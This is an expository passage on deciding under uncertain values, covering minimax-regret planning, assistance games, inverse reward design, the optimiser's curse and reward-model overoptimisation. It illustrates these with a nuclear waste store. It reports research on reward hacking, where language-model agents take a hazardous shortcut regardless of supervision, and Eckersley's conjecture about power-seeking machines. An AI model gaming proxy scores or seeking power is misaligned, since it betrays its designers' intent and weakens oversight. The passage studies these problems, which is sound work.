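*Parity and Comparability* divides Chang's argument into three parts. The first is that some pairs do not stand in any of the three usual relations. B is neither better nor worse than C, and they are not equally good, since a small discount on C does not make it better than B. The second is that such pairs can still be comparable. A version of C so unsafe that it is clearly worse than B is comparable to B, and a series of slight improvements could turn it into C. If no slight improvement can make two comparable things incomparable, B and C must be comparable. The third is that these pairs are not just cases where it is vague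 which of the usual relations holds.

The argument from slight improvements is open to doubt because, as with Thoma's flats, a series of slight improvements might turn comparable options into incomparable ones even though no single improvement does so.

If the ministers have a preference but don't know what it is, more thought or experience may reveal it, so waiting may be worthwhile. Meanwhile, they can assign probabilities to the possible weights and compare the designs by their average value. Any two designs will then be either ranked or equal, so the trap from C-plus to C cannot arise while the probabilities stay the same. The case for the discount is also stronger, because the large contract has the higher expected value under every possible weighting, and one of those weightings is the true one.

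If B and C are on a par or incomparable, no study can find the missing weight. Averaging over the feasible weights is then a way to decide, not an estimate of what the ministers want. The ministers need a rule that keeps a series of choices consistent, and they must take responsibility for the choice themselves. Chang argues in *Parity, interval value, and choice* that parity also has practical consequences that incomparability lacks, which become clear once we distinguish three senses in which a choice can be rationally permissible.

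Gustafsson adds that people can have a preference between two options they have not yet compared, because their preference depends on how they would rank the options if they did. The ministers should therefore compare B and C carefully before deciding that they cannot rank them, and ask what further information could settle the choice. If visiting a retrievable store abroad might change their minds, they should consider going. If they cannot think of anything that would help, waiting longer would only keep the waste in temporary storage.

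## Planning with an uncertain reward function

When the ministers swapped between designs B and C, they knew what each swap would bring, and their earlier choices didn't affect the next offer. Running a waste store for centuries is harder to plan, because each decision changes what later governments can do and chance affects the results. Planners handle such problems by giving a number to each action in each situation. A realistic problem may need hundreds of these numbers, and the ministers will be sure of few of them.

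### Policies and visit frequencies

A Markov decision process describes a problem of this kind using a set of states (such as "store open" and "store sealed"), a set of actions, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. A reward function gives a number r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a discount factor makes later rewards count for less. A policy specifies which action to take in each state, or the probability of taking each one.

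Suppose the ministers review the store once a decade and use a discount factor of 0.9. At each review they can keep it open or seal it for good. Each sealed decade is worth 5 points, including the decade in which they seal it. An open decade leaves the waste retrievable but exposed, and the ministers can say only that it is worth between 2 and 8 points.

Every policy has visit frequencies f(s, a), the expected number of times it takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. Its value is

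value(f, r) = Σ r(s, a) × f(s, a)

Keeping the store open for ever gives 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 discounted decades, so if each open decade is worth r points, the policy is worth 10r. Sealing it immediately is worth 50. A policy's value is a weighted sum, like the score of a design, with visit frequencies as the scores and rewards as the weights. Methods for unknown weights therefore apply here, but there are usually far more unknown rewards than unknown weights, and too many policies to list.

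### Finding the policy with the smallest regret

Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, describe a method they first published in 2009. It starts with a feasible set R of reward functions, based on limits the user has given for each reward, answers to questions, or observed behaviour. For a policy f and a reward function r, regret has the same form as for single choices, with g standing for any rival policy:

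regret(f, r) = max over g of [value(g, r) − value(f, r)]

Minimising the largest regret over R means finding the policy f that allows the smallest number δ for which

value(g, r) − value(f, r) ≤ δ for every policy g and every r in R

There are infinitely many of these conditions, so the computer adds them one at a time:

1. It finds the policy with the smallest largest regret, considering only a short list of reward functions and rival policies. The list can start empty.
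2. An imaginary adversary searches all of R for the reward function and rival policy that give this policy the most regret.
3. If that regret is higher than the δ from step 1, the computer adds the adversary's choice to the list and returns to step 1. Otherwise it stops.

The waste store takes three rounds, if the first policy is to seal it at once.

| Round | Policy | Adversary's value for an open decade | Adversary's policy | Regret |
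|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seal at once | 8 | Keep open | 80 − 50 = 30 |
| 2 | Keep open | 2 | Seal at once | 50 − 20 = 30 |
| 3 | Five discounted decades open, five sealed | 2 or 8 | Seal at once or keep open | 15 |

In the third round the adversary cannot push the regret above the 15 that the computer had already calculated, so the search ends. The ministers could carry out this policy by tossing a coin now, or by sealing the store with a 1 in 11 chance each decade. Few governments would do either, but sealing the store after six or seven decades comes close, with a largest regret just under 16. Maximin would seal the store at once, because every open decade lowers the total if it is worth only 2 points.

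The adversary has to choose one reward function for the whole plan. If it could choose a new one each decade, the calculation would be simpler, but the policy would guard against combinations of rewards that cannot be true together.

### Which rewards to ask about

Regan and Boutilier narrow the feasible set with yes-or-no questions such as "Is r(s, a) at least b?", where b is halfway between the current limits. In the example, asking whether an open decade is worth at least 5 points removes all the regret, because if the answer is "yes" the ministers should keep the store open, and if it is "no" they should seal it. Someone who finds such numbers hard to judge can instead compare a certain outcome with a gamble.

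With many unknown rewards, the computer also has to decide which one to ask about. It could pick the reward with the widest gap between its limits. A second strategy multiplies each gap by how often the current policy or the adversary's policy visits that state and action, and picks the largest result. Suppose the ministers put the reward for drilling back into a sealed store between −1,000 and 0. The computer would ask about drilling before anything else under the first strategy, but never under the second, because neither policy ever drills.

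Regan and Boutilier tested both strategies on simulated users who always answered correctly. Their first test used 20 random problems, each with 10 states, 5 actions and therefore 50 unknown rewards. With the second strategy, the largest regret fell to zero after fewer than 100 questions on average. The policy was already nearly optimal after fewer than 50, and the rest served to prove it. Users answered no questions about most of the rewards and up to eight about a few. At the end, the gaps still had 68 percent of their original total width, so the computer had found the best policy while most of the reward function remained uncertain.

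The second test was about dividing three units of computing resources between two servers as demand changed. It had 90 states and 10 actions, or 900 state-action pairs. With minimax regret, regret was almost zero after 200 questions, which covered only 12 percent of the pairs. When the researchers used maximin to choose both the policies and the questions, the questions covered 68 percent of the pairs and the policies lost more value. Minimax regret led to more informative questions, so after the first few it gave a higher guaranteed value than even maximin, which aims for a high guarantee. However, maximin took much less time to compute.

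Real users will make mistakes that the simulated ones did not. Regan and Boutilier point out that people may confuse an immediate reward with long-term value. A minister might rate a decade with the store open highly because the store can still be sealed later. The planner already accounts for later choices, so it would count that advantage twice.

### Why the calculation is hard

Xu and Mannor (2009), in *Parametric regret in uncertain Markov decision processes*, proved that finding the minimax-regret policy with unknown rewards is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every large case in a reasonable time unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. They also gave efficient algorithms for favourable cases. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) proves a similar result for problems with uncertain transition probabilities.

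Regan and Boutilier's exact method was practical only for small problems, but a faster approximation changed the minimax regret by well under 10 percent on average. Later algorithms consider only potentially optimal policies for the adversary, since it needs no others. *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (Oh and Kim, 2012) divides the feasible set into regions, each with its own best policy. The algorithm starts in one region and crosses every boundary until it finds no new regions. It was orders of magnitude faster than an earlier method, but its running time grows in proportion to the number of potentially optimal policies, which can be very large.

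In *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, Regan and Boutilier keep only some of these policies. As the user answers questions, their program drops policies that are no longer potentially optimal and uses the time saved to add others. It can also calculate how large the error in its approximation might be. In tests, that error fell to well under 1 percent of its starting value once the program had found 500 policies.

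*Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (2020) calculates a plan's regret by adding up the extra expected cost of taking each action instead of the best action at that point. When the uncertain costs and transition probabilities vary independently, this lets a computer find the exact minimax-regret policy one step at a time.

### Why uncertainty alone does not bring caution

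The ministers could give each possible reward function a probability instead of preparing for the worst one. Suppose function rᵢ has probability pᵢ. If nobody can learn more about the rewards, a policy has the same visit frequencies whichever function is true, and its expected value is

Σᵢ pᵢ × [Σ rᵢ(s, a) × f(s, a)] = Σ [Σᵢ pᵢ × rᵢ(s, a)] × f(s, a)

The bracket on the right is the average reward, so the best policy is the one that does best under the average reward function.

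Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that an open decade is worth 8 points and a 60 percent chance that it is worth 2. The average is 4.4, so keeping the store open has an expected value of 44 points, compared with 50 for sealing it. The planner seals the store at once, just as it would if it were certain that an open decade was worth 4.4 points. Sealing is permanent, and there is a 40 percent chance that it yields 30 points less than keeping the store open.

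The average also depends on how the analysts scale the reward functions. Doubling every reward in one function does not change which policy that function favours. But if the analysts double every reward in the function that values an open decade at 8, keeping the store open averages 76 and sealing it averages 70, so the choice reverses. The analysts therefore need a common unit before averaging. In the example, the 5 points for a sealed decade provide one, but candidate functions from different people may not share a unit.

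If the ministers could learn which value is right by asking a question before they choose, they would keep the store open in the first case and seal it in the second. The expected value would be 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 50 = 62, so asking is worthwhile if it lowers that value by less than 12 points. The averaging proof does not apply here because the visit frequencies depend on the answer.

### Learning from the person who knows

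*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game between a person and a robot. Inverse reinforcement learning means working out a reward function from someone's behaviour. In the cooperative version, only the person knows the reward function, but both players receive the person's reward. This gives the robot a reason to learn what the person wants and the person a reason to teach it. Researchers now call such models assistance games.

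In one example, the person makes two office supplies and the robot then makes many more. The person values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ. The robot does not know θ and can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 to the person and one of each is worth 1, so someone working alone would make two staples. A robot that expected people to behave this way would then make 90 staples, worth 45.9. In the best joint strategy, the person makes one of each, giving up 0.02, and the robot takes this as a sign to make 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

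Demonstrations meant to teach can therefore be more useful than efficient ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a simulated navigation task with 500 random reward functions. The robot did better after demonstrations that visited several valuable places than after ones that went straight to the best place and stayed there.

In the game, the person knows the reward function. But ministers planning a first waste store may not know how much an open decade is worth, and if Slovic is right, they may form a value only when someone asks. A robot that treated their first choices as signs of a settled value would infer too much from them.

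### A stated reward as evidence

A person may also state a reward function directly and get it wrong. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the stated function as evidence about the true one. Designers usually have particular situations in mind, so the function they write down shows what they want in those situations and may show nothing about others. In symbols,

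P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour that the stated reward produces in the design setting)

A higher β means a more skilful designer. Each candidate's updated probability is its prior probability multiplied by this likelihood, rescaled so that the results sum to 1. The scaling factor inside the likelihood is hard to compute because it covers every function the designer might have written, and each requires solving a planning problem. The researchers therefore approximated it.

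Suppose the landfill agency writes a scoring formula that ignores reversibility. All its landfills were equally hard to undo, so neither the formula nor the agency's past choices are evidence of how much reversibility matters for a waste store.

In the 2017 experiment, a designer wrote a reward function for a robot that had to reach a target quickly while staying off grass. The training map had dirt and grass but no lava, and the designer forgot that lava might exist. Lava covered 5 percent of the test maps. A robot that optimised the reward function as written often drove through the lava. Inverse reward design made the robot avoid it much more often, because reward functions that penalised lava fitted the training map as well as those that did not.

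In a harder version, the robot had no lava detector and received 50 numerical readings for each square of the map. The method still worked well when the designer based the reward on the raw readings. All the robots did worse when a program first classified each square as dirt, grass or target, because the program could misclassify lava as a target.

Uncertainty about the reward was not enough to make the robot cautious. The averaging result implies that a robot maximising expected reward would have used the average value of lava, which might have been harmless. The researchers instead drew a sample of possible reward functions and planned for the worst of them. This required a zero point for comparing rewards. If the robot compares every route with staying where it is, it tends to stay put when very unsure, much as Bewley's rule favours the status quo. Comparing routes with typical behaviour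 on the training map worked best in their tests.

Planning for the worst makes the robot avoid good surprises as well as bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that the robot would avoid a giant pot of gold, and they suggest asking the designer about unfamiliar things. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, keeps the same assumption about how designers choose rewards.

### Assistants that allow for unclear goals

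*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) applied assistance games to a problem with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work. It trained an assistant to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft without being told which house they wanted. A standard learning method produced assistants that built almost nothing, because early in training most of their guesses were wrong and reduced their reward. The paper's method, also called AssistanceZero, separates predicting the goal from choosing an action. Its assistant built about 27 percent of the house and reduced a simulated person's building actions from 200 to 158.

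Real people rated the assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant that had learned by imitating an expert and 4.0 for a human expert. The first assistant also learned from corrections. When someone broke a block that made a wall too tall, it removed the other blocks at that height.

These results depend on how well the simulated person resembles real people. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight simulations. Those that only maximised reward predicted people's actions poorly and built much faster than people do. The most useful ones combined imitation of real players with some planning.

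Language models face a similar problem when a request is ambiguous. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026), a model lists several things the user might mean and estimates how likely each one is. It then simulates the user's answers to a possible question and works out how much those answers would improve its actions. It asks only if the expected gain exceeds the penalty for asking. By the same calculation, a question was worth up to 12 points to the ministers.

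In a test of household planning, this method satisfied 56 to 59 percent of users' preferences while asking about a fifth as many questions as a model trained specifically to ask them, which satisfied 44 percent. It also did about 6 points better than always asking. When users could easily correct a wrong answer, the method often acted first instead of asking. Ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions as they put more effort into reasoning, so extra reasoning did not make them better at judging when to ask. The users in these tests were language models, and real people may be less patient or clear.

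*Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) instead trains a model to follow numerical penalties given in its instructions. A user in a hurry can then raise the penalty for asking a question without retraining the model.

Work on robots and on the underlying theory suggests what such assistants can achieve. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, identify a class of games in which a robot can work out the goal from a single human action, provided that the person chooses the action to be informative and the robot expects this. They demonstrate it with a simple block-building task. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a person and an assistant who interact many times, where what the person wants can change each time. In the long run, the two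 can learn to get at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the reward that the best fixed pair of strategies would get. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held conjecture is false. The guarantee does not cover people whose wishes change in response to what the assistant does.

### When the candidates are wrong

All these methods depend on the list of possible reward functions. If every function on the ministers' list ignores whether residents accept the store, a function that includes acceptance has a prior probability of zero, and no evidence can raise it. Regret bounds fail too, because the adversary can choose only from the feasible set. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example from their lava maps. If the robot saw terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue, and its candidate reward functions were all weighted sums of those amounts, probably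 none would match the true reward.

A person may also have no true reward function, as Thoma argues of the flat-hunter. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that assistance games allow for uncertainty about which utility function a person has, but not about whether they have one. A planner could represent incomplete preferences with a set of reward functions, as Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok's theorem allows, but it should not then expect to narrow the set to one by asking more questions.

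In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) question whether preferences are a good model of human values. They first object to an assumption in many systems that people make random errors but are more likely to choose better options. Inverse reward design assumes the same of designers. Real errors are often systematic. For example, people overestimate small probabilities, and a system that ignores this may conclude that they care more about a rare accident than they do.

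Another objection is that a reward for each state and action cannot express some goals that extend over time. Suppose the ministers want every generation to review the store once before anyone seals it. Whether sealing is acceptable then depends on who has already reviewed it, which the states "open" and "sealed" do not record. The analysts can solve this by adding the history of reviews to the state, but only if they realise that this history matters.

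Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that people form preferences from reasons and values, so a system that learns only the preferences can miss why people hold them. They think an AI assistant should follow the standards of a good assistant, which the people it affects should agree on, instead of maximising one user's preferences. They still accept learned rewards for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against each other. Tan Zhi-Xuan later co-wrote the 2026 paper on clarifying questions, which deals with such tasks. A waste store counts as one only if the ministers and residents accept that safety can be exchanged for reversibility or money.

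### Should a machine's goal be uncertain?

Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that machines making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not have a single exact objective. He starts from a result by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius about ranking populations. The first population is a group of very happy people. Making them slightly happier and adding many people whose lives are barely worth living does not seem worse. Giving everyone the same welfare, just above that of the added people, then seems at least as good because it is more equal. Finally, making everyone a little happier is an improvement. By these steps, a huge population with lives still barely worth living is better than the original one, but most people would say that the original was at least as good.

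These four comparisons form a cycle, so no complete ranking can satisfy them all. Eckersley suggests leaving some of them open. At least two have to stay open, because any three would settle the fourth by transitivity. Alternatively, a machine could assign a probability to each comparison. Every complete ranking violates at least one comparison, so the probabilities of violating them add up to at least 1, and at least one must be 1/4 or more. For a cycle of n + 1 comparisons, at least one must be 1/(n + 1) or more.

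A machine with an uncertain objective still needs a rule for acting when it cannot rank its options. Eckersley considers doing nothing, asking a person, choosing at random and looking for a clearly better option, and finds none ideal. Among other approaches, he proposes taking the action most likely to be best if it leads the next by a set margin, and otherwise asking for supervision.

He also conjectures that powerful machines certain of their open-ended objectives will almost always try to take power away from others, who might get in their way, and that machines uncertain of their objectives will not do so unless those others threaten a wide range of objectives. He does not prove either conjecture, but he offers an analogy with human politics, where totalitarian movements have often claimed moral certainty.

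The averaging result is a reason to doubt the second. A machine that assigns probabilities to utility functions, maximises their expected value and cannot learn more will act exactly as if it were certain of the average. Eckersley's probabilities give only the chance that one outcome is better than another, not how much better, so there may be nothing to average. But a machine that always took the action most likely to be best would be just as decisive. Whether uncertainty restrains a machine therefore depends on its decision rule, particularly on whether it asks or waits when its possible objectives conflict.

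## What strong optimisation does to an inaccurate goal

A program that searches thousands of waste-store designs will find more good ones than a team comparing four. It will also find more designs that look good only because of errors in how they are scored. If the errors are random, the chosen design will mostly just turn out less good than its score suggested. But if the score leaves out something that matters, raising it further can make the actual design worse.

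### The optimiser's curse

Suppose engineers estimate the value of many designs, and their estimates are right on average. The design with the highest estimate will still tend to be worth less than they think, because lucky errors help designs reach the top. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimiser's curse in 2006. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a short proof. Let c be the design with the highest estimate and b the one that is truly best. Then

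estimate(c) − true value(c) ≥ estimate(b) − true value(b)

because c's estimate is at least as high as b's and its true value is no higher. The right-hand side is zero on average, so the left-hand side must average zero or more.

If all the options are equally good and the errors are independent and normally distributed, the option with the highest estimate is overestimated by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the error among 3 options, 1.5 among 10, 2.5 among 100 and 3.2 among 1,000. With a standard deviation of 5 points, the best-looking of 1,000 designs would seem, on average, 16 points better than it is.

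The curse is weaker when the options' true values differ. Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction to their original paper considers three options whose true values are one standard deviation of the estimation error apart. The highest estimate belongs to the best option 73 percent of the time, and it is too high by 0.54 standard deviations on average, more than twice the figure they first published. Shared errors also matter less, because a mistake that raises every design's estimate equally, such as one about the local rock, does not help any design to win.

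Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, which describes what values such options usually have. If true values and errors are both normally distributed, the corrected value is

prior mean + [prior variance / (prior variance + error variance)] × (estimate − prior mean)

For example, if the designs' true values have a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, and the errors have a standard deviation of 5, the fraction is 10²/(10² + 5²) = 0.8. An estimate of 85 is corrected to 60 + 0.8 × 25 = 80. Choosing by corrected values removes the curse, because each corrected value is already the average true value given the evidence, and choosing on the same evidence does not change that average.

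When all the estimates are equally reliable and share a prior, the correction lowers expectations without changing the choice, but it can change the choice when some estimates are less reliable than others. A reader's comment on *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* describes nine boxes that each hold 45 coins but have labels ranging from 36 to 60 because of random errors. A tenth box is accurately labelled 50. Anyone who takes the box with the highest label gets 45 coins instead of 50. The correction can prevent this mistake, but only if the person choosing has a reasonable idea of how many coins such boxes hold.

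Companies that run many experiments can get a prior from their records. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) does this for product tests at Meta. The paper points out that the Bayesian correction is enough when a company tests many different changes and launches the best, but not when it tests one change repeatedly and counts only the successful tests. A country building its first waste store has no such records. *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* argues that Bayesian corrections are often unrealistic for decisions with large and poorly understood uncertainties.

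The correction also assumes that the estimates measure the right thing. With normal errors of this kind, a higher estimate always means a higher expected true value, so further searching may disappoint the ministers but should not harm them. That is no longer true if the estimates leave out an objective.

### Leaving out something that uses the same resources

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study a robot that optimises an incomplete score for a person. Their model makes four main assumptions:

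- The person cares about L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. The robot's score covers fewer than L of them and rises with each one it covers.
- The attributes compete for resources. A continuous function C rises with every attribute, and only states of the world with C ≤ 0 are feasible.
- Each attribute has a lowest possible level.
- The robot keeps changing the world until its score is as high as the constraint allows, or goes on raising it without limit.

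If the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the score will be at its lowest possible level. If any were higher, the robot could reduce it further and use the freed resources to raise its score.

The main theorem gives the conditions under which this is disastrous. Suppose that for every level of utility u, however low, the set of feasible states worth at least u to the person is compact. Here this means roughly that nobody can keep pushing the world in one direction without making it either infeasible or worse than u. Then optimising any incomplete score eventually brings the person's utility down to any given u or below, provided that a missing attribute can fall far enough. Conversely, if the set is not compact for some u, the robot can fully optimise some incomplete score while repeatedly returning to states worth at least u.

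The condition holds, for example, if the extra benefit from spending more resources on an attribute eventually shrinks to almost nothing, and the attributes contribute separately to both utility and resource use. A small increase in a neglected attribute is then worth far more than a small increase in one the robot has already pushed very high.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four levels can add up to at most 100. Suppose the levels start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16, and the score counts only revenue and engagement. As the system raises these two together, the total first climbs to 20, when all four levels are 5. It then falls to 14.1, when revenue and engagement are both about 7.1 and the other two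 are zero. The score has risen from 2 to 14.1, but the designers are worse off than at the start. If they had seen only the early results, they would have thought the score was working well.

The waste analysts have some protection because their scores run from 0 to 100. If acceptance deserves a weight of 0.3, forgetting it can lose them at most 30 points. But they set 0 at the worst level the country would consider, and a search program could produce designs far below that level on an objective nobody is measuring.

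Either of two changes to the model prevents the loss. The first is for the robot to leave every unmentioned attribute unchanged. If its score also values the mentioned ones as the person does, any gain in the score is a real gain. This requires the robot to protect attributes that nobody has listed. The second is for the person to keep updating the score so that it covers whatever matters most at the time. That works if the robot never wastes resources and changes the world slowly enough for the person to react. If the robot might waste resources, the only guaranteed way to avoid a loss is to switch it off at once.

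A score based on a complete list of attributes can still be bad if it rewards a means as though it were an end. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent passes through an intermediate state to reach a valuable goal, then must spend a long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. If the score gives the intermediate state a twentieth of the goal's reward, the agent scores highest by staying there for ever. If a round trip takes 100 steps, pursuing the goal earns about a hundredth of the goal's reward per step, while staying in the intermediate state earns a twentieth.

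### Why rare, extreme errors are worse

Even when a score covers everything, the result of optimising it depends on how often it is wildly wrong. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the score as the true value V plus an error X. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. An error is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a high level falls more slowly than any exponential curve as the level rises, and light-tailed if the chance falls at least as fast as some exponential curve, as it does for normally distributed errors.

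Suppose true values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the errors are independent of the true values and have a variance of 3. The table compares normal errors with errors from a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has the same variance but heavy tails.

| Score | Expected true value, normal errors | Expected true value, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
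| 10 | 2.5 | about 0.4 |
| 20 | 5 | about 0.2 |

When errors are normally distributed, a very high score usually comes from a good option and a lucky error together. When errors are heavy-tailed, a very high score is much more likely to come from a single huge error, so an option that scores 20 is probably little better than average. Kwa and colleagues prove that if independent errors have sufficiently heavier tails than the true values, the expected true value of options scoring above a threshold falls back to the overall average as the threshold rises. If the errors have very light tails and the true values have no upper limit, that expected value grows without limit.

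Mudd and colleagues' correction is based on the opposite assumption, that some product changes really do have large effects, so it barely adjusts very large estimates. This works if the errors are normally distributed, but not if the errors themselves produce the extreme estimates.

The distinction matters for language models, which developers often train against a reward model that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. To limit the damage from the reward model's errors, they penalise the language model for moving away from its original behaviour. They measure how far it has moved by KL divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the new and old probabilities of its outputs.

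Heavy-tailed errors can make this penalty ineffective. Suppose one output in a billion has an error above 1,000 points. A policy that produces such outputs 1 percent of the time adds about 10 points to the average score, but its KL divergence from the original model is only about 0.15. The harmless policy of generating two answers and keeping the better one has a larger divergence, about 0.19. Kwa and colleagues show that with heavy-tailed errors, a policy can reach any average score with an arbitrarily small divergence while being no more useful than the original model.

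In tests of two open reward models on tens of thousands of text sequences, the rewards looked mostly light-tailed. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because the guarantee for light tails also requires the errors to be independent of the true value. In one counterexample, the errors are normally distributed with mean zero but occur only for options of middling value, so the options with extremely high scores are all mediocre.

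### Measurements on trained models

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports an early, careful measurement of how far optimisation can go. Human judgements were too expensive, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model instead. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers, then used these to train smaller proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Finally, they optimised answers against each proxy and checked them with the gold model.

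As optimisation continued, the gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score closely followed

- d × (α − β × d) when a program generated n answers and kept the one the proxy rated highest
- d × (α − β × log d) when reinforcement learning trained the language model against the proxy

where α and β depend on the proxy. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues fitted it using up to 1,000 answers per question, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more data generally raised the peak, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. Normal, independent noise cannot explain the fall, since it would make the gold score rise with the proxy score. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on the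 true value.

The problem can occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train directly on people's comparisons.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured how the best achievable result depends on the amount of preference data. In their model, true rewards are normal with standard deviation σ, and a policy based on M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K can improve on the original by no more than

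σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given question. Once K exceeds the logarithm, this limit stops rising, so further optimisation brings only risk. Data also has sharply diminishing returns. Doubling the limit set by the data takes about four times the logarithm, which means going from roughly 100 relevant comparisons to 100 million.

Their experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score grew almost exactly as √(log M). For the smallest proxy, log M fitted nearly as well, but √(log M) fitted significantly better for the two larger proxies when the labels had no noise. As in Gao and colleagues' work, the "true" reward came from another model, so these numbers may not apply to human preferences.

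Language-model agents can also score well on a proxy without further training. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave four models from 2025 a set of small grid games with a visible score and a hidden score that measured what the designer wanted. In a game with a hazardous shortcut, the models took it whether or not a supervisor was present. GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 on the visible score and 13.4 on the hidden one.

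The models were not told the aim of each game, so some failures may have been misunderstandings. When the researchers told one model to complete laps of a track, its hidden score rose from −9.1 to 22.0, but another model scored 48.4 without that instruction. Good hidden scores could be misleading too. One model did well in a game about accepting shutdown, but in its reasoning it described the shutdown tile as an item to collect. Training smaller models on the visible score widened the gap between their visible and hidden scores, because they settled on a rewarding strategy before discovering the safe one.

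### Ways to limit the damage

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that describing the goal more fully may take more information than people can supply. For agents with a fixed goal that depends only on outcomes, they identify conditions under which random behaviour is safe but a sufficiently capable agent tends to cause a catastrophe. A coding agent for an electricity grid, for example, would need considerable skill to do serious damage. Limiting an agent's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces valuable results. Other defences change how the agent chooses without limiting its capability.

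*Quantilisers.* Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed choosing at random from the better part of some ordinary range of behaviour. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains the motivation with a program that has to make money on the stock market and might crash the market in the process. A quantiliser starts with a baseline, such as the designs that experienced engineers would produce. It ranks them by the score, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one at random in proportion to its baseline probability. No design then becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before, so for any kind of harm that is never negative,

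expected harm ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of the baseline

Suppose one in 1,000 of the engineers' designs has a serious hidden flaw. With q = 0.1, the quantiliser picks a flawed design at most 1 percent of the time, even if the score favours the flaw. Taking the best-scoring of 1,000 designs gives no useful guarantee, because it can make a rare design up to 1,000 times as likely. The quantiliser's bound is also stricter than that of a KL penalty, which allowed the one-in-a-billion outputs to become ten million times as common.

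Quantilising weakens the search. If scores are normally distributed, the top tenth averages 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 3.2 for the best of 1,000. *When to use quantilization* concludes that the method suits tasks where fairly common actions do much better than plain imitation, and that otherwise imitation is usually best. The guarantee depends on how safe the baseline is, and nobody has a tested baseline for a first waste store. The guarantee also weakens over a series of choices. If a program quantilises three choices separately with q = 0.1, a harmful combination could become 1,000 times as likely as under the baseline.

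Jobst Heitzig and colleagues have developed aspiration-based agents, which aim for a range of results instead of a maximum. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) describes an algorithm that keeps the expected total on each objective within a chosen set, without combining the objectives into one score. The algorithm can then use safety criteria to choose among the qualifying policies. The agent gives up any improvement beyond its aspirations, and it needs a model of how its actions affect the world.

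Expected totals can also hide extreme results. If the ministers wanted reversibility between 60 and 70, neither design B, which scores 80, nor design C, which scores 50, would meet the aspiration. Tossing a coin between them would meet it on average, with an expected score of 65. Objectives missing from both the aspirations and the safety criteria are also unprotected.

Satisficing, Herbert Simon's rule of taking the first acceptable option, limits how many options a person examines, but it can still leave them with a large optimiser's curse. If all the options are equally good and the person accepts the first with an estimate at least one standard deviation above average, that estimate is too high by 1.5 standard deviations on average, about the same as if they had chosen the highest of ten estimates. A lower standard reduces this error but accepts worse options when the options differ in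 quality. Kwa and colleagues' threshold result implies that when errors are heavy-tailed, a very high standard selects almost entirely for error.

A standard that adapts can also drift. *Modeling Managerial Search Behavior based on Simon's Concept of Satisficing* (2021) models managers whose aspirations follow their past changes in performance, so after a run of declines they may come to accept a further decline.

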